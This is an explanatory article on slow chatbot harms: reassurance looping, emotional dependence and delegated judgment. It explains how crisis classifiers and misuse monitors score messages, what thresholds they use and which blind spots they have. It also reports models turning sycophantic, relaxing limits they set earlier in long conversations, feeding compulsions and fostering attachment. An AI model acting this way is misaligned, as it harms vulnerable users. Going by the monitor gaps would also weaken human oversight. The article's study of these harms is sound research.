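# Slow, cumulative harms from chatbots and how to detect them

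## How chatbots detect a crisis, and what those detectors are not built to see

Slow, cumulative harm from chatbots builds over many exchanges, none of which would count as harmful alone. Some people keep asking the same question for relief that soon fades (compulsive looping). Some come to need the chatbot for comfort or decisions so much that it crowds out other people or their own judgment (dependence). Others gradually move towards a belief through repeated exchanges, without new evidence (belief drift). One person can experience all three.

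The companies behind the large chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), built much of their monitoring of users' wellbeing for emergencies rather than slow harm. When a user writes that he wants to die, software has to detect it immediately and show him a helpline. Anyone who sets out to monitor slow harm will be tempted to reuse that software, so it helps to know how it works and what its limits are.

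### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. A crisis classifier checks conversations for signs of acute danger, such as suicidal intent, and triggers a set response when it finds them. In a December 2025 post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer site, for moments when a user might need further support.

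The classifier usually gives a piece of text a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises the more the text resembles the examples of danger in its training data. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system acts on scores above it. The system can flag something harmless (a false positive), as when a nurse revising for an exam on suicide prevention gets a helpline number, or it can miss a person in real danger whose words score too low. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cases but more false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

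*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for a detector with a different target. It describes a method that Anthropic uses to find people misusing Claude, for instance for cyberattacks. After each reply, the system gives the model a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also raised a false alarm on about 1% of harmless conversations, so most of its alarms could still be false if the harm is rare enough. Because the method was measured against another classifier, a kind of harm that neither system detects would not count as a missed case, and this could easily happen with slow harm.

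### From a message to a banner

When a message arrives in a typical crisis pipeline, one or more classifiers score the text while the chatbot composes its reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company can run several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm. If every score stays below its threshold, nothing further happens. If the crisis score crosses its threshold, the system can take one or more of three actions.

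The simplest response is a crisis banner, a box on the screen with a helpline number. Another is to steer the model toward a safer reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the conversation. Anthropic's published example of steering concerns spam and malware, but the same mechanism would work for a distressed user.

The most expensive response is human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out such a process, mainly for threats of violence. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. For users at risk of self-harm, OpenAI describes offering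 local crisis resources and encouraging them to contact a professional or someone they trust. If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, OpenAI may also alert the parent when its system and reviewers detect possible acute distress.

Anthropic's pipeline for suicide and self-harm is the best publicly documented of its kind. In December 2025, the company described a classifier that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. A flag brings up a banner that lets the user chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find resources for their country. The listings, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and the Samaritans in Britain, come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified crisis services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's written protocol on suicide and self-harm also covers users who want advice on helping someone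 else in distress.

By November 2026, the banner could also lead to a digital safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, according to Anthropic's help article *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. In about five minutes, a user writes down their own warning signs, things that help them cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. A detection system separate from Claude produces the banner. The user can dismiss it with no consequences for their account, and it then does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that someone does not need than miss someone who could use it, which suggests it wants a low threshold for showing the banner.

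Anthropic describes no memory for the banner beyond that two-hour pause. The protocol also doesn't mention a human reader at any point on the automated path. When a concern reaches staff another way, such as through a report from a user or a third party, they assess the individual risk, weighing how specific and imminent it is.

### How well this works on actual crises

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how often its classifier errs. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and 5,005 pieces of content reported to the American clearing house for child exploitation. For suicide and self-harm, it links to the protocol but does not give the number of banners shown or any error rates.

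Anthropic does publish tests of a neighbouring component, the replies that the model itself writes. In the December 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 56% of longer test conversations. Its successor Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and 86%. The same gap shows in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document that accompanied that model in September 2026. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single messages and behaved appropriately throughout 60% of conversations, with a margin of 14 points either way. With the Claude.ai system prompt the figures rose to 100% and 94%. (Anthropic revises these tests between releases, so the 60% does not show a decline from 86%.)

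Part of the gap arises because small error rates add up over a conversation. A model that handled each reply properly 97.2% of the time, independently of the others, would get through ten replies without a lapse only about 75% of the time. But Anthropic's reviewers also found that in extended conversations across several kinds of harm, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which looks less like chance. So even for acute danger, near-perfect scores on single messages are little help in predicting how a model will handle twenty of them.

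*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, which has a crisis banner, on short patient stories written by clinicians. Fourteen of the stories involved suicidal thoughts, and the researchers ran each one in 16 variants. The banner appeared for four of these stories and never appeared for the other ten, in 160 attempts. One story described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when the story contained only his symptoms, but in none of 16 attempts when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on whether he was in danger. Across the set, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one.

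In the same study, ChatGPT Health never underrated the urgency of textbook emergencies such as stroke, in 128 responses. But it underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses about a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, where the urgency lies in how the condition is developing. This is only limited evidence about slower harms, because it comes from two clinical scenarios that develop over hours, not months. Still, Ramaswamy and colleagues call for emergency detection that considers the sequence of states a patient passes through instead of relying on a snapshot.

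Other outside tests found better results. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates technology for families, tested Claude with accounts that represented teenagers. When testers signalled crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and did not back down when they pushed back or changed the subject. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut material, such as roleplay about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots detected distress well but frequently failed to refer the user to help. On balance, current systems seem fairly good at responding to people who say plainly that they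 are in danger, but worse when the signs are less clear.

### Why companies began with emergencies

Detecting suicidal crises was a sensible place to start. A low threshold is easy to defend because a missed crisis can end in a death, while a needless banner takes the user one click to dismiss. A plainly expressed crisis is also recognisable, often from a single message, so developers can collect examples, label them and test against them.

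Companies that detect suicidal intent also have an agreed way to respond. They can refer the user to a helpline, where trained people were handling such crises long before chatbots existed. Clinicians also widely recommend safety plans.

Unlike a crisis, slow harm has no obvious beginning. Two reasonable reviewers might disagree about whether it has happened, and it is unclear what a banner would link to. The focus on emergencies can shape even the response to complaints about other harms. KQED reported in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* (2026) that a growing number of lawsuits accuse chatbots of cultivating loops of emotional dependency. Amid those suits, Google announced a redesigned hotline feature for conversations that suggest a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. A hotline is relevant to the suits that allege chatbots led users to self-harm,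 but it does not address emotional dependency.

### Ruth's ninety nights

Ruth, an invented user, asks a chatbot every night for three months whether a twinge in her chest is heart disease. Five of her messages, also invented, show how the conversations progress.

| Night | What Ruth writes | What is going on in her life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I get a twinge on the left side of my chest when I lie down. Could it be heart disease?" | She mentions the twinge to a friend the same day. |
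| 23 | "My heart tracing came back normal. Can a normal tracing miss something?" | The good news calmed her for one evening. |
| 51 | "Same twinge again. Is it more likely to be muscle or heart?" | She has stopped asking her friends about it. |
| 74 | "Why would two doctors both say I don't need another scan?" | She asks the chatbot before and after every appointment. |
| 90 | "What do doctors leave out when they tell a patient her heart is fine?" | She believes that her doctors are hiding something. |

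Ruth's messages fall outside what Anthropic says its detection covers. She doesn't express a wish to die or hurt herself, ask on behalf of someone in danger, or write fiction about suicide. Each message is a question that a healthy person might ask once and forget. Suppose that a crisis classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives her messages scores between 0.01 and 0.04. If it judges each message separately, it flags none of the ninety, because each score is below the threshold and no part of the system adds them up.

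The chatbot's replies might look just as harmless. It could tell her every night, correctly and kindly, that a brief twinge often comes from muscle and that she should get help if the pain spreads or she becomes breathless. A reviewer who read only one of these exchanges would probably approve of it.

Anthropic's help article lists emotional distress among the topics that may bring up the banner, so if the threshold is low, a frightened message on a bad night might trigger it. Ruth would then see a helpline number and an offer to make a safety plan for suicidal thoughts that she does not have. She would dismiss it, and the two-hour pause would be over well before the next night. Nothing in Anthropic's published description suggests that the system would connect that flag with the other eighty-nine nights.

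How much of Ruth's story a monitor can register depends on its unit of analysis, meaning what it scores:

- **A message.** The monitor scores each of her questions separately and finds a worry about health.
- **A conversation.** The monitor scores everything in one chat. If Ruth keeps a single chat open for three months, the repetition is there to find. If she opens a new one each night, every score starts from nothing.
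- **A person over time.** The monitor scores her history across chats. This is the first unit that reliably contains both the nightly return and the turn against her doctors. It also requires the company to keep and analyse a record of her fears about her health.
- **The whole user population.** The monitor measures a rate, such as the share of users who ask the same health question on more than thirty nights in three months. A rise after a model update would be a warning about the model. It would not tell anyone that Ruth needs help.

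OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several conversations, suggests something more concerning. It says it has strengthened ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs in long, high-stakes conversations. But in the review process it describes, staff look at a user's wider pattern of behaviour once a system has flagged the account or a conversation, and the system may never flag Ruth's.

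The crisis classifier misses Ruth's case for two reasons, and fixing only one would not be enough. First, it looks for suicidal intent, and it would find none even if it were run over all ninety nights at once. Second, it judges each message separately. A health anxiety classifier that did the same would flag Ruth on the first night, but it would also flag everyone else who felt a twinge that evening and went to sleep reassured.

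## Compulsive looping: asking again for relief that does not last

Clinicians call what Ruth does every night reassurance-seeking. Long before chatbots existed, they were treating it in people who kept asking a partner, parent or doctor the same question.

### How relief keeps the question alive

On a typical night, Ruth goes through five steps:

1. She feels a twinge and wonders whether it is her heart (doubt).
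2. She asks the chatbot (question).
3. The chatbot tells her that a brief twinge usually comes from muscle (reassuring answer).
4. Her fear drops within seconds (brief relief).
5. She feels another twinge, or wonders whether she described the first one properly, and the fear comes back (returning doubt).

Asking brings relief, so she asks more often. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that people repeat a behaviour because it takes away something unpleasant. The relief is immediate and the harm builds up over weeks, so the habit can grow even in someone who knows it doesn't help.

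Asking also affects how dangerous the twinge seems. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) draws on research into health anxiety to explain that reassurance lowers fear for a while but strengthens the belief that the threat needed checking. When Ruth wakes up well, she can credit the asking, and she never finds out that she would have woken up well anyway.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts, called obsessions, and perform compulsions to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, just as handwashing can. People with OCD often ask covertly, and ask for more reassurance when an answer doesn't feel certain enough, according to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026). When relatives go along with a compulsion, a response therapists call accommodation,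 symptoms often get worse.

Health anxiety is excessive worry about having or developing a serious illness. Its online form is cyberchondria, repeated searching for health information that leaves the person more distressed. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a strong pooled correlation of 0.63 between health anxiety and cyberchondria, but this doesn't show whether either causes the other. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. Monitoring only a chatbot's answers therefore can't show whether they helped.

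People can also loop through co-rumination, in which two people go over a problem again and again, speculating about its causes and dwelling on how bad it feels, without necessarily wanting a verdict. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in a 2002 study of children's and teenagers' friendships, which linked co-rumination to closer friendships but also to more depression and anxiety. Co-rumination is hard to spot because the conversations feel like support and do provide some.

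A chatbot can easily fill the friend's role in co-rumination. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Goichman-Magril, 2026) describes a man with relationship problems who turns to a chatbot at his lowest moments. It comforts him and validates his feelings, but it knows only his side of the story. The article also describes a study of 810 simulated conversations with nine models, in which supportive replies sometimes reinforced avoidance and the problem could intensify as a conversation went on. When the researchers replaced one reply at the point of escalation with a more measured one, the later replies improved. The study is relevant to co-rumination but doesn't measure it, and simulated users can't show whether a real person ends up feeling worse.

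### What a chatbot changes

Reassurance from other people is limited, because friends are asleep at three in the morning and relatives lose patience. Zaboski and colleagues call this resistance therapeutic friction, meaning the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person has to endure to learn that the fear was unfounded. The amount of friction depends on how fast an answer arrives, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, what it costs, and how often the person can ask before the source refuses.

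A chatbot can reduce friction in each of these respects. It replies in seconds at any hour and does not tire. Unlike a leaflet, it can also word each answer differently. Ruth's chatbot might write "very unlikely" on Monday and "unlikely" on Tuesday, and she could spend Tuesday night worrying about the missing "very". If an answer doesn't satisfy her, she can rephrase the question until one does. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would do the same damage, and that products differ in how much certainty they offer.

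Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, can make compulsive looping worse. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, the model may accept the premise and list remote possibilities in a soothing tone, which gives them more to worry about.

Chatbots also make the problem less visible to other people. *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026) cites research suggesting that people go to others for emotional support but go online when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. One Reddit user with OCD joked that their friends probably thought they were better, when they had only switched to asking ChatGPT.

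### The evidence so far

Zaboski and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no study had yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with the learning that OCD treatment depends on. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* makes a similar point about health anxiety, saying that direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria is not yet established. Researchers do have a small number of detailed descriptions.

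The most detailed account comes from Pan, who has panic disorder and studied his own use of ChatGPT over three years. He and his co-authors drew on 87 conversations and reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms, 31 of which involved ChatGPT. In one episode, he reported a blood pressure of 150/90 and feared sudden death. He measured again and got nearly 160. Half an hour later, he wrote that it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT responded to the word "finally", telling him that a normal number had become his permission to feel safe and asking him to stop. He mentioned only after this that he had taken more than 30 readings in that half hour.

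So a chatbot can recognise a loop. Pan classified 792 of ChatGPT's replies by their main role. In 97, ChatGPT mainly tried to interrupt his checking, and in 114 it mainly reassured him. He can't say how often the interruptions worked, and the records don't show whether he stopped measuring in the blood-pressure episode. He did all the classification himself, and he is one technically skilled patient with good access to care.

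*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with an anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey first used ChatGPT for work emails in 2024. Over two years she came to ask it whether her messages sounded aggressive, what a partner meant by a text and whether graduate schools would accept her. She would revise a draft and ask, "How about now?" She used it several times a day in uncertain periods but could go days without it in calm ones. Asking for admissions predictions made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. The report relies on Hailey's own account and her clinician's observations, with no standard measures, and it cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

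In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI to carry out compulsions by seeking reassurance, confessing, or having it make decisions for them. Some posters said that AI always helped. One said that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, and another said that it had encouraged a compulsion. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and the sample was not random, so the figure does not show how common this use is among people with OCD.

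The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. A writer with OCD describes in Prospect how they kept going back to ChatGPT while knowing that seeking reassurance online was a compulsion. Clinicians' blogs tell similar stories. In the survey *OCD, Suicide, AI*, the psychologist Logan Smith asks whether people with OCD use AI for reassurance and whether this goes with more severe symptoms. The field lacks this kind of evidence. Whether such heavy use amounts to an addiction is a separate dispute.

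There is good reason to believe that chatbot loops happen, since several people have described them in detail and the mechanism is well known from other settings. Nobody knows how common they are, or whether chatbots make them worse than search engines do. Pan felt less caught up in looking up illnesses with ChatGPT than he had with search engines.

### Signs that a monitor could count

A monitor has to detect looping from behaviour, because users with OCD may have no diagnosis to mention. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed. But every sign of looping can also have an innocent explanation.

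| Sign | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions close in meaning | Messages that ask what an earlier one asked, in any words | A student is revising and asks until the answer sticks |
| Shrinking gaps | Time between one asking and the next | A programmer is debugging against a deadline |
| Late-night sessions | Returns to the same topic between midnight and 5 a.m. local time | A nurse works nights, or a parent is up with a baby |
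| Small changes to an answered question | Added details, requests for a percentage, "Are you sure?" | A patient has remembered a symptom that matters |
| The same question in a new chat | Near-identical questions across chats within an hour | A careful user knows that chatbots make mistakes |
| Repeated readings or photographs | Blood pressures, heart rates or pictures of the same mole | A doctor has asked the patient to keep a record |

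These signs come from case accounts and clinical commentary, such as an educational article on OCD.app that describes people changing a detail, asking for a percentage or opening a new chat to see whether it agrees. They have not been tested as a way to detect looping. To count the first sign, software can convert each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ruth's questions on nights 1 and 51 would get similar numbers, but her question on night 74, about why two doctors don't want another scan, might not.

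The gaps between Ruth's questions would also look unremarkable, because she asks once a night throughout. Someone whose gaps shrank from a day to three hours to ten minutes would stand out much sooner, even though Ruth's loop has lasted longer.

What the person does after a good answer is probably more informative than any of these counts. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how someone knew when to stop. People seeking useful help stop when a task is finished, while people seeking reassurance stop when they feel a certain way. The programmer returns with a new error message and leaves when the program runs, but Ruth returns with no new information. A monitor can't observe her feelings, but it could check whether each question adds information and whether she ever stops asking after a full answer.

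Even this check would miss some people. Hailey had a new draft each time she asked "How about now?", so her loop looked like editing. A clinician at the psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt writes that she has used AI both as a tool, to compare pillows, and compulsively, to seek reassurance about her child's sleep. A reviewer might not be able to tell the two uses apart from a log of her questions.

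Counts of messages can also badly understate a loop. In the blood-pressure episode, Pan typed three readings and took more than thirty.

How much someone uses a chatbot is a weak sign of trouble, but a change in use may be a more useful one. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean psychiatrist recalls that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and wonders whether monitoring their use could predict relapse. This is one doctor's impression, and someone with a new physical illness would also have more questions to ask.

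### Why a kind, correct reply can still feed the loop

A teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use, a discussion group for clinicians, describes Ashton, a 17-year-old with OCD and a fear of skin cancer. The case does not specify whether he is a real patient. After a year of therapy, he was checking his skin far less. Then, for two months, he secretly uploaded photographs of marks on his skin and asked an AI whether they looked cancerous. The AI replied that the marks were not obviously concerning. This was medically reasonable, but the relief was brief, each new mark started the cycle again, and he relapsed.

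The loop only needs answers that bring relief, so it can form even when every answer is correct. If the chatbot tells Ruth the truth about muscle pain ninety times, she may come to believe that she can't get to sleep without hearing it.

More careful answers don't necessarily solve this. When Pan told ChatGPT that he had taken his prescribed sedative, it listed serious reactions to watch for. His panic had begun to ease, but the list gave him new bodily signs to check. Another time, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within a given range for 48 to 72 hours. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now, and ChatGPT said yes and gave him more criteria.

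Developers can also reward the wrong reply without meaning to. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test in which a teacher with a lump near her collarbone asks for reassurance and says that it helps "for maybe twelve minutes". AI judges scored the replies for advice restraint, giving 9.0 to a comforting reply from GPT-4.1 and 4.5 to GPT-5's reply. The teacher did ask the model to hold back advice, but a developer who trained a model towards that score could make it better at giving relief that does not last.

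Not every reassuring answer is harmful. ChatGPT once explained to Pan that fast breathing can make the hands and feet tingle, and he could use that explanation the next time without asking again. He came to recognise the feeling, and he doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025.

### What clinicians advise instead

The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention. The patient faces the feared situation and resists the compulsion long enough to learn that the disaster doesn't happen, or that the uncertainty is bearable. For someone like Ruth, this would mean feeling the twinge without asking for reassurance.

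Karr suggests that when the urge to ask comes, the patient set a timer for five minutes, then lengthen the delay as it gets easier. The patient chooses and practises this delay, unlike a break reminder from an app. Karr also has patients answer the fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not", which deliberately leaves the question open.

Zaboski and colleagues propose similar steps for chatbots. The patient first allows herself one question, without follow-ups or rephrasing, and later makes small decisions without asking at all. She can also instruct the chatbot to decline requests for reassurance. However, she could get round this by opening a new session, and checking that the instruction still works can itself become a ritual. Nobody has tested these steps with chatbot users, but they are a reasonable place to start because the general approach has strong support.

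Clinicians don't recommend refusing to answer at all. Someone with chest pain first needs a medical assessment, and Pan's psychiatrist warned that clinicians must consider heart disease in particular before recommending this kind of chatbot support more widely. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes the chatbot's aim as gently limiting reassurance while encouraging the user to tolerate uncertainty.

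Zaboski and colleagues also warn that a patient who stops asking a chatbot may turn to search engines, forums or family instead. If Ruth's nightly questions stopped, her chatbot's monitor would record an improvement whether she had recovered or gone back to asking her friends.

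## Dependence on a chatbot for comfort and decisions

By night 74, Ruth had stopped asking her friends about her chest and was consulting the chatbot before and after every appointment. Both habits began with a worry about her heart, but even if a scan settled that worry for good, she might still turn to the chatbot first whenever she felt upset or had something to decide.

The two forms of dependence are emotional dependence, where the chatbot displaces other people, and delegated judgment, where the person stops deciding things alone. They can occur separately. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening about his divorce and no longer returns his brother's calls may be emotionally dependent even if he ignores its advice. A student who can't send a text message without first checking it with a chatbot may feel no affection for the chatbot. OpenAI calls unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT "emotional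 reliance" and has estimated how many users show signs of it each week.

Emotional dependence on AI and over-reliance on it for thinking seem to affect different people. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* Emotional dependence was linked to loneliness, a tendency to worry about rejection, and seeing the AI as humanlike. Over-reliance for thinking was linked to academic stress and trust in AI. A monitor that looks only for loneliness could therefore miss people who over-rely on AI for thinking. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may mix the two.

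### How use turns into need

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots start using them for social and emotional support within a few days, sometimes without intending to. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT for this than companionship apps.

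Emotional dependence can grow through ordinary conversation. The user confides something, the chatbot responds warmly and without judgment, and the user confides more. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how this cycle strengthens both the relationship and the user's reliance on it. Meanwhile, the user's friends hear less, so they have fewer chances to help.

People can come to rely on a chatbot's judgment because they get good results. Some of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) said that their grades had improved when they handed their learning over to a chatbot, and the improvement encouraged them to continue. Others thought it helped them make the right decisions, and one felt a "need to talk to a chatbot" before making any decision. Like Ruth, someone who always asks first rarely finds out that they would have been fine without asking. In an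 extreme example from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of disempowerment, a user sends more than 50 messages about whether to leave a partner.

People often blame four features of chatbots for dependence, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Warmth.** Kirk and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, described below, and found that it increased attachment.
- **Constant availability.** Dagnino and colleagues found that emotionally dependent users tended to see AI as reliable and always available. This comes mostly from one-off surveys, which can't show that availability caused the dependence.
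- **Memory.** Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) argues that a chatbot that remembers a user's history seems to understand them without explanation, which deepens dependence. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some people a chatbot with access to their earlier chats, it mostly made no difference over four weeks, although the participants clearly noticed the memory. It might matter more after a year, when there is more to remember.
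- **Engagement incentives.** Some companion apps unlock new abilities for people who visit often, or make the bot seem to need a daily visit, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*.

A company can also encourage dependence without these tricks. Developers often train models on people's preferences in short, single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that very friendly models are most appealing in those conversations.

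### What OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies, one of how people already used ChatGPT and one a randomised trial.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built a set of 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each one uses a language model to label a conversation yes, no or unsure on a single question. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and possible dependence. If one of these returns yes, the system runs related classifiers from a set of 20 narrower ones, which check for things such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

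The team ran these classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. They had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they treat the results as statistics about groups, not as reliable judgments of individual conversations. A company would have to validate the classifiers much more thoroughly before using them to contact particular users.

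The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. About 6,000 of the people studied were heavy users who spoke mostly English and had each ranked, on at least one day, among the top 1,000 people for voice messages. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But the classifiers went off regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people, which an average across all users would have hidden.

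Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users over three months. For each person, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line to those daily figures. A rising line for the dependence classifier would mean signs of dependence were appearing in a growing share of that person's conversations. Among people who used the feature on at least 14 days, most lines were flat or falling, but a small number rose. This is a simple way to monitor a person over time, but the researchers couldn't use it to tell whether the model's behaviour or something in the users' lives had caused a change.

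A short survey also received 4,076 replies. Among the roughly 400 people whose survey answers could be compared with their conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. These results are all correlations.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial of ChatGPT use. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days, using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

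Only differences between these assigned groups can be interpreted as causal. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

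Even these estimates are not cleanly causal. The analysis adjusts for time spent, but the voices led people to spend more time, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. More than 60% of recruits also didn't finish the study, and those who did may have been unusual.

The trial's most widely relevant finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone who had a bad month might have both talked more and felt lonelier. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial also provides little information about people who talk for hours.

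Across the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as holidays or the time of year.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, designed a trial to test whether a chatbot's friendliness causes users to become attached to it. They modified an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. Turning the adjustment up made the model more "relationship-seeking", meaning that it was warmer and funnier, claimed feelings more readily and seemed more invested in the user. Turning it down made the model cold and formal.

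The researchers made five versions of a chatbot and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking models felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting it, and dependence can develop when someone keeps wanting something they enjoy less and less.

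Participants could show their feelings through their actions as well as describe them. At the end, they could give up some extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high in a separate group who had talked to a model only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups.

People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models, because the most effusive version put them off. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unmodified Llama model and 1 is the most relationship-seeking version, attachment peaked at about 0.5. They placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, so ordinary commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

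Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This is not a rate of dependence, because the researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and normal fluctuations could put some people in this group by chance. The randomised comparison is more informative. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics.

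Relationship-seeking models neither improved nor worsened mental health over the four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They also relied on the AI more, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This greater reliance is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that personal topics slightly reduced dependence. The trials used different questionnaires and comparison topics, so it would be premature for a company to treat emotional conversation itself as a warning sign.

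### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the Journal of Consumer Research, found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. A housebound person with nobody to talk to in the evening could benefit a good deal from such an app.

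Chatbots can also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

The benefits are less certain when researchers follow people for longer or compare chatbots with stronger alternatives. In another experiment covered by the Association for Psychological Science, researchers randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a random fellow student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than journaling did.

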